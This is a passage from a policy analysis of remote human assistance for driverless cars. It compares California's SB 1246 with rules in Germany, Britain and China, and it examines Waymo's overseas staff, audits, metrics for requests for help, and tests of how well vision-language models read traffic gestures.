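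SB 1246 adds to these duties from July 2028. A company will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its own planning. It will also need enough staff for remote workers to respond immediately to every request for support, except when the telephone network fails for reasons outside the company's control. Read literally, these rules would prevent a repeat of the December backlog. In practice, a company that doesn't plan for a citywide power cut will calculate a maximum that is too low to handle one.

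Before SB 1246, companies had no duty to send anyone to a stranded car (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). The new law requires them to dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or obstruction, or when an official asks for one. Officials here include public traffic-control and parking-enforcement staff. A traffic-control worker directing cars at a broken traffic light will therefore be able to summon a technician if the car can't interpret the worker's gestures and the remote assistant can't help.

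Cities can sue for up to $5,000 for each violation of the dispatch rules and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These are modest sums for a large fleet. Even if all of the roughly 63 cars that people had to retrieve after the December power cut had qualified for the higher penalty, the maximum would have been about $630,000. That is less than $1.60 per paid trip in a single week, based on the 400,000 weekly trips Waymo reported in February 2026. Losing a permit would be a much stronger threat, and the DMV can restrict where, when and with how many cars a company operates.

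The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June draft, warned that requiring companies to notify officials of any fault that could affect several cars could overwhelm dispatchers with minor alerts. The final law applies only when a fault immobilises, or is likely to immobilise, a substantial number of cars in one area.

Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of how they handle obstructions and emergencies and how quickly their technicians arrive. The DMV will publish summaries for each manufacturer, and these should show which companies are slow to rescue a stuck car. The records do not have to include how often an assistant gives a wrong answer.

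### Germany, Britain and China

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to create the legal role of Technical Supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off a driverless vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must reach a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, even if the supervisor has approved it.

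This deals with the waiting car better than either side of the American dispute does. The supervisor who says "go" has a legal duty to assess the manoeuvre, but isn't responsible for every movement of the steering wheel. A 2022 ordinance added the qualifications, including a driving licence and a technical education in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. The technical education seems less relevant than the licence to reading a police officer's gesture, though it may help when a sensor fails.

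Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duties on organisations. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. On journeys where nobody on board can take charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. Under a 2018 act, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove whether the software or a remote assistant made the mistake before getting paid.

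China's 2023 national guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff if the city government agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles. A reader of Koopman's article heard at a webinar that Chinese companies now have more than ten vehicles per supervisor. This is hearsay, but it would be far above the guidelines' limit of three. Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for damage when the car is at fault. The owner can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the damage.

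| Place | Who needs qualifications | Who must be reachable | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal level | No general rule for remote assistants | No general rule | Mostly a matter for state law |
| California | Remote assistants and remote drivers | A remote person, within 30 seconds, for emergency officials | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations; general liability law covers crashes |
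| Germany | The Technical Supervisor | The Technical Supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, who must insure the supervisor too; the supervisor if negligent |
| Britain | The operator needs a licence | The operator has to deal with problems on the journey | The insurer pays first, then recovers from whoever was at fault |
| China | Remote safety staff | Remote safety staff | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |

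The United Nations leaves most of the question of responsibility to national governments. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 treats an automated driving system as meeting that requirement if it complies with national rules on the technology and its use. The amendment doesn't settle whether a remote assistant shares responsibility when their advice is wrong.

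### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants outside the United States. About half of them work in two cities in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence. Markey's staff called this an unprecedented safety risk, saying that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of American road rules. They also argued that overseas centres may come under foreign data-protection laws. In his first letter to the companies, Markey warned that such centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", who could take control of thousands of vehicles, according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026).

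McNamara replied that overseas staff must pass drug tests, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. They learn the road rules for the places where the cars drive, train for each task and retrain every six months. Waymo keeps the most complex tasks for its American event response team. An outside contractor manages the overseas staff under Waymo's direct supervision, and Waymo's program managers work with the contractor's supervisors on quality checks.

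Waymo's training addresses the complaint about road rules better than a US licence would. A Michigan licence is little evidence that somebody knows Texas law, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. Motional has a few remote assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and there is no obvious reason they would be worse at interpreting a street scene. A test on the rules of each city an assistant serves would be more relevant than a driving licence. Waymo says it trains people on those rules, but gives no pass rates or results by location.

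A licence also gives an employer a record to check. Aurora requires a US licence partly for this reason, and wants at least five years of driving history. Waymo continuously verifies its overseas staff's licences with the Philippine authorities.

Social understanding is harder to test than knowledge of road rules. Somebody who learned to drive in Manila may read an American officer's wave differently from an American, or may be better at reading dense, informal traffic. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' accuracy, so the argument about guiding cars from abroad rests largely on assumptions. It would help if Waymo published error rates for the same type of request at each of its centres.

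On security, McNamara described encrypted connections, hardware keys for logging in, restricted buildings and a ban on personal devices, and argued that the ADS would reject unsafe guidance. Rejecting such guidance makes it hard for an intruder to steer a fleet into obstacles, but it gives less protection against false answers about signals and gestures. An intruder could presumably also cause trouble by leaving requests unanswered. Both risks exist in other countries as well as the Philippines.

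Markey's report relies on the companies' letters and includes no testimony from remote assistants. The letters contain little about pay. Interiano wrote that Aurora's assistants are employees who can receive bonuses, shares and benefits. McNamara didn't describe the terms for Waymo's contract staff, who can lose their certification immediately after a mistake. That rule protects passengers from assistants who make errors, but it also gives assistants a reason to keep quiet about answers they doubt. Aurora, by contrast, described a policy against retaliation for reporting fatigue or safety concerns.

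### What the voluntary checks cover

Where there are few legal rules, companies point to the best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published in 2023. It defines remote assistance and gives guidance on how to train assistants and how they should respond to a request. Aurora, a member of the consortium, told Markey that it "led the charge" to create the definitions and that its own remote assistance conforms to the document. Companies have good reason to write such guidance because they know the work best. But following it is voluntary, and the companies that claim to meet the standard helped to define it.

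Waymo went a step further in 2025 and had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, audit its remote assistance programme. By McNamara's account, the auditors:

- assessed the training and how Waymo carries it out in practice
- spent several days at one remote assistance facility, watching training and daily work
- examined whether the work counts as remote assistance or as remote driving
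- covered cybersecurity

The audit confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow the consortium's best practice. McNamara believes Waymo was the first company to undergo such an audit.

The audit is better evidence than a company's own assurance, especially because the auditors watched people at work. But McNamara did not name the facility, so it is unclear whether the auditors visited the Philippines. He also did not say how many live requests they observed or how many answers were wrong. An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows its procedures, and a company can follow them while its assistants still occasionally misread a scene.

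The audit can't settle the argument with Koopman either, because it applied the consortium's definition of remote assistance, and he disputes what the industry counts as assistance. An assistant who told a car that a red light was green would have met that definition by giving information. To assess the danger in such answers, an auditor would need a sample of recorded requests, the assistants' answers, and what the cars did next. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could supply all three, but it treats detailed incident logs as confidential.

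## Is the need for human help shrinking?

Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, and Motional says one common kind of request has almost disappeared. Both claims are plausible, but neither company has published enough to show whether remote assistants are doing less work in total, or whether the cars have become better at interpreting people's behavior.

### What the companies' figures show

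In February 2026, McNamara told Senator Markey that Waymo expected this improvement to continue, but he gave no numbers. He also wrote that requests do not grow "in a 1-1 ratio" with mileage, which suggests that total requests were still growing, but more slowly than mileage. For example, if a fleet doubles its mileage in a year and its requests per mile fall by 40 per cent, it sends 20 per cent more requests.

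Waymo has grown quickly since then. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. In February, Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 a week across all its cities. The request rate would therefore have had to fall fast just to keep total requests from rising. Waymo also now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody to drop off, so a growing share of empty miles could lower the number of requests per mile without any change in the software.

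Motional gave actual percentages. About 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, and by early 2026 that had fallen to about 6 per cent. Wempe credited better lane-changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. This is good evidence that the mix of requests has changed, but a share can fall while the total rises. Suppose that Motional had 100 requests in some period in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles:

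- If the 10 other requests stayed at 10, there is now less than one static-obstacle request, and the total has dropped to about 11.
- If the 90 static-obstacle requests stayed at 90, there are now 1,410 others, and the total has risen to 1,500.

Wempe's explanation makes the first case more likely than the second, though he did not give a total or break down the other 94 per cent. His examples were atypical traffic controls in pick-up areas and emergency scenes, so the remaining requests may well tend to need social understanding.

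### A measure that would settle it

Most of the available figures can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the car's judgement.

| Figure | How it can fall without better judgement |
|---|---|
| Requests per mile | The company makes the software less ready to ask, or adds easy miles |
| Share of requests about static obstacles | Other requests become more common |
| Stops of two minutes or more | Staff answer faster |
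| Answers from a person that changed what the car did | The car makes more mistakes without asking |

Driving more easy miles can greatly reduce how often a fleet asks for help. Suppose a fleet sends 10 requests per thousand miles on city streets and one per thousand on freeways. If freeways grow from 10 to 50 per cent of its mileage, the overall rate falls from 9.1 to 5.5 requests per thousand miles, a drop of about 40 per cent with no change in the software.

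Waymo uses a fleet-wide message to mark regions with power cuts. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in January that this reduces the number of requests about dark traffic lights, but a person still recognises the power cut.

California already collects data that come close to a public measure of how often driverless cars need help. The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A common definition would address May Mobility's complaint that companies' numbers are not comparable, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. The measure would also miss most remote assistance, since a typical answer at Waymo takes seconds.

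The last figure in the table is the most useful, but only if a company reports it by type of request, for the same streets each year, alongside the mistakes its cars made without requesting help. Waymo may already have a way to count those mistakes. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "Critic" that reviews the fleet's driving for faults, including breaches of traffic law. The Critic would catch a misread school bus only if it interpreted the bus better than the car did, so checking its results would still require evidence from outside sources, such as the bus cameras in Austin.

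### How an answer becomes training data

Companies expect requests to keep falling partly because each answer can teach the software something. Motional describes how this works when a remote assistant draws a path around an obstruction:

1. The car follows the path until it is clear of the problem.
2. The company stores the path with what the car perceived at the time, including what it took each nearby object to be and how far the path stayed from it.
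3. Engineers use these records to train a neural network that generates paths. Nobody has to label the data by hand.
4. When a car gets stuck in a similar place, the network recommends a path, and the remote assistant reviews it.

A path that fails is also useful as an example of what to avoid. Motional also uses its remote assistants to test new software. Before a new model goes into the cars, the assistants judge whether the solutions it generates are any good.

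This should work well for scenes that recur. Motional describes, for instance, a busy pick-up area at a Las Vegas casino, where cars face much the same layout and kind of congestion every day. Within a few weeks, the company could collect hundreds of examples and compare the paths that worked.

Motional acknowledges that this approach works less well for rare scenes. A car might meet a fallen mattress only once a year, so it is hard to gather enough examples, and Motional suggests the effort may not be worthwhile. That is a sensible view for a mattress. It is less reassuring for an armed arrest, which is also rare, because a mistake by the car would do much more harm.

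Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator can generate situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, including what the car's laser sensors would detect. It seems most useful for physical events. A simulated officer can only gesture in ways the model has learned, so the simulation may leave out the odd, improvised signals that driverless cars struggle with.

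Local custom poses a different problem because a stored path records where the car went, but not why the assistant thought it was acceptable. An assistant may have used a driveway because people in that street tolerate it, but the same manoeuvre could annoy residents a few miles away. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, who study traffic gestures, point out a related problem. If a driver goes when the light is green and an officer is also waving, software that learns from the drive can't distinguish which signal mattered until the two conflict.

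Wrong answers are the most troubling case, because a car can follow one and still get through. Motional says it knows "with the utmost confidence" that a drawn path worked, because a car has driven it. By that standard, the assistant's wrong "No" in Austin would count as a success, since the Waymo car got past the school bus without touching anybody. To keep such answers out of the training data, somebody has to check whether each manoeuvre was lawful and considerate, as well as whether it ended the delay.

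The fourth step adds another risk because an assistant's approval of a path the network recommended may become a new training example. If assistants approve too readily, the network learns mostly from its own recommendations.

### Models that reason about a scene in words

The more ambitious approach is to give the car some of the remote assistant's general knowledge. Vision-language models can describe scenes that were not in their training data because they learn from huge collections of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys systems that use these models' reasoning to make driving decisions, and describes them as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes.

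Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part handles quick driving decisions, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets camera images of complicated scenes. Both feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

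By August 2026, Waymo was citing a police officer's hand signals at a crash as an example of where the model helps, by supplying "hints" about what the officer means. Waymo gives no figure for how often the hints are right. It relies on such models, but says that by themselves they respond too slowly to control a moving car and are not good enough at judging where things are.

Other companies make similar claims. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says in *LLMs Take the Wheel* that its software repeatedly checks camera images against the phrase "emergency vehicles" and can detect a police car on the highway without specific training. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher says that Gemini correctly interpreted an entire rare road scene, down to a distant petrol station. These claims are believable, but companies choose which examples to show. Recognising a police car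 is also much easier than working out what the officer beside it wants.

### How well the models did in published tests

The most relevant test of gestures is small and somewhat dated. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) filmed one actor making eight gestures or combinations, such as telling the driver to stop or reverse. They split the videos into 62 clips of eight frames each and had three models sort the clips into nine categories. For comparison, they sorted descriptions written by licensed drivers in the same way.

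| Source of the answer | Correct | F1 score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

The F1 score combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. It helps reveal when a model gives the same answer to everything, as two of these models nearly did. Qwen2 labelled 56 of the 62 clips "stop", and VideoLLaMA2 labelled 53 of them as somebody hailing a ride. VideoLLaMA3 did better, but mistook "reverse" for "stop".

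The test made the task harder for the models in some ways and easier in others. The models were given only eight frames, about a quarter of a second, which is very little time to recognise a wave, while the drivers saw the whole video and its title. However, the actor stood one or two metres from the camera in front of a white wall, with no traffic, rain or second officer. The researchers also chose small models that run on a single graphics card. They left out ChatGPT-4o, but in an informal trial it described a girl with her arms at her sides as raising one and waving or pointing.

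Bossen and colleagues also recorded 18 videos of real police officers directing traffic during a bike race. This footage is much closer to what a remote assistant sees, but they published it without labels and did not test the models on it. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) concludes that vision-only models are not yet reliable enough to interpret traffic gestures where safety depends on it, and suggests adding sound, such as whistles and sirens. It relies on the same two video sets, so it is not independent evidence.

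None of this shows how well current models read gestures, because the ones tested were already modest by 2025 standards. *OmniTraffic* (June 2026) tested stronger models on a broader set of questions about traffic scenes. Of the 11 models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro did best overall, with 72.4 per cent correct against 92.9 per cent for people. The best model scored 98.9 per cent at identifying which view of a junction an image showed, and models were fairly good at recognising special vehicles. But accuracy fell to 56.4 per cent on questions about how traffic changes over time, and to 39.2 per cent on matching a camera view to a map-like view from above.

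Those weaknesses matter for reading gestures, because a wave unfolds over time and the car has to work out which lane the officer is waving at. The weaknesses are also consistent with what Waymo says about its own model's spatial awareness. However, 12 of the 14 scenarios were simulated, so the scores are weak evidence about performance on real streets.

Models seem to plan better in unusual scenes when the prompt includes a few examples. *LongTail Driving Scenarios with Reasoning Traces* tested models on videos of rare driving situations, with explanations written by people, and found that their plans were brittle without such examples. A company with thousands of recorded requests could supply them, perhaps choosing ones from the same city. Using past answers this way would cost less than retraining the whole system, though it would pass on wrong answers just as easily.

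Rule exceptions pose a separate difficulty because a car must first establish which rule applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes software that classifies a scene, finds the laws that cover it, and turns them into requirements for the car. It warns that language models can easily hallucinate, or produce false information, when searching through so many scenes and legal provisions. Even perfect legal knowledge would not have helped in Austin, where the car needed to know whether the bus's signals were on. There seems to be no published score for how well these models recognise that a stopped school bus has its signals on.

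A better test of social understanding would measure whether a model can identify whose gestures to follow. Bossen's master's thesis describes acted videos in which an apparent police officer and a civilian direct the driver in opposite directions. The model has to recognize the uniform and give the officer's gestures priority. A remote assistant would probably find that easy, so it is a good minimum standard for any software meant to replace the assistant.

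### Could a model answer the requests?

A vision-language model could run in the remote assistance office instead of on board the car. It could answer the car's requests before a person does, or recommend answers as Motional's path network does. Its slowness would matter much less there, because a remote assistant already takes seconds to respond. It could also answer hundreds of cars at once, which would have been valuable during the San Francisco power cut.

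The main objection is accuracy, because a model that got a third of its gestures wrong would be dangerous if the car acted on its answers. It might still be useful for checking a person's answers, with a person looking again whenever the two disagree. A model's mistakes probably overlap less with a person's than another person's would, so it might have flagged the wrong answer in Austin. But this depends on the kind of mistake. A model that outputs "stop" for nearly everything, like Qwen2, would contradict almost every decision to go, and staff would soon ignore it.

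A shared model would also repeat its errors across the fleet, just as a mistaken message about a power cut would.

### Will the job disappear?

The companies expect the need for human help to shrink, and their best evidence is that it is already small. According to the February figures, Waymo's remote assistants spent less than two minutes on the average trip. But the companies do not predict in their letters that the role will vanish. McNamara wrote that Waymo will maintain a mix of local and international remote assistance as it expands around the world. Motional says its cars will need occasional help "at least for the near future", and the comparison with the orange implies that eliminating the last of that help may never be worthwhile.

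Koopman expects people to remain involved throughout this decade and probably the next. He says engineers had automated about 98 per cent of driving thirty years ago, but did not complete even one cross-country drive without human help until early 2026. He accepts that newer models may handle more of the rare cases, but doubts that they will be safe enough on their own any time soon. Even a safe car would sometimes get stuck and need somebody to get it moving.

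Koopman also supposes that the industry keeps expecting remote assistants to "evaporate any month now", and points out that this was wrong when he wrote about it in early 2025 and still wrong a year later. He is right that the assistants are still there, but a year is a short test, and the need for them could be falling even though the early forecast failed. Koopman describes the aim as reducing human attention until the business is viable, which is close to what the companies say they are doing. The main disagreement is over how far human attention can fall before safety suffers.

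His stronger argument is that later gains may be harder than early ones. Static obstacles were one large category at Motional, so improving one skill removed many requests. But suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will meet about 400 of these events a week, and fixing ten kinds will remove only about four. A steep early fall in requests is therefore a poor guide to what happens next. The best reply is that software able to reason about unfamiliar scenes could deal with many kinds at once, so the forecast depends heavily on how accurate language models are.

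Driverless cars may need human help with social situations longer than with others, because people keep creating new ones. Researchers writing in The Conversation made this argument about surprises in general, and it is more convincing for social ones, since people also adapt to the cars. Bossen and colleagues wonder whether pedestrians will use the same gestures once they know that nobody is at the wheel. If they don't, recordings of how people signal to human drivers will become less useful. But the need to interpret such signals may also be modest. Bossen and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which pedestrians communicated explicitly in only 2.7 per cent of road crossings.

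California requires that emergency officials be able to reach a remote person quickly, which will also keep some of these jobs in place regardless of what the software can do.

### Fewer requests, less practice

Rarer requests could also make the remaining ones harder to answer well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person does little on an ordinary day and loses skill, but has to step in when something unusual happens, when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone, may require the most investment in training.

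Some of this fits remote assistance poorly. She also worried about people who stop paying attention after watching a machine for hours, but most remote assistants wait for a request instead. And because they serve a whole fleet, how much practice they get depends on how many requests each person answers, not on how often each car needs help. If requests halve and the company halves its staff, each remaining assistant answers as many as before.

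But a company can't cut its staff that freely, because it needs enough people for a power cut, and from July 2028 California will require enough to respond immediately at the busiest times. Suppose a certain type of question about police officers comes up 50 times a week and 300 assistants share the work. Each assistant gets one about every six weeks. If better software reduces the number to five a week and the staff stays the same, each assistant gets one about every 60 weeks. The remaining questions will also tend to be the ones that are hardest for the software.

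Remote assistants would get even less practice if they approved a model's recommendations, because checking an answer exercises less judgement than working one out. No published study seems to have measured whether they lose skill in this way, so the argument is based on experience in other industries.

Waymo's arrangements help to prevent it. Its assistants train on recordings of real events and have to recertify every six months, so they could see a rare scene more often in training than at work. If all the questions about police went to 30 specialists, each would again get one every six weeks, but 30 people would not be enough if hundreds of cars met police at dark junctions on the same evening. A company could instead test all its assistants on recorded scenes during quiet periods, which would keep them in practice and show the company how often they are wrong.
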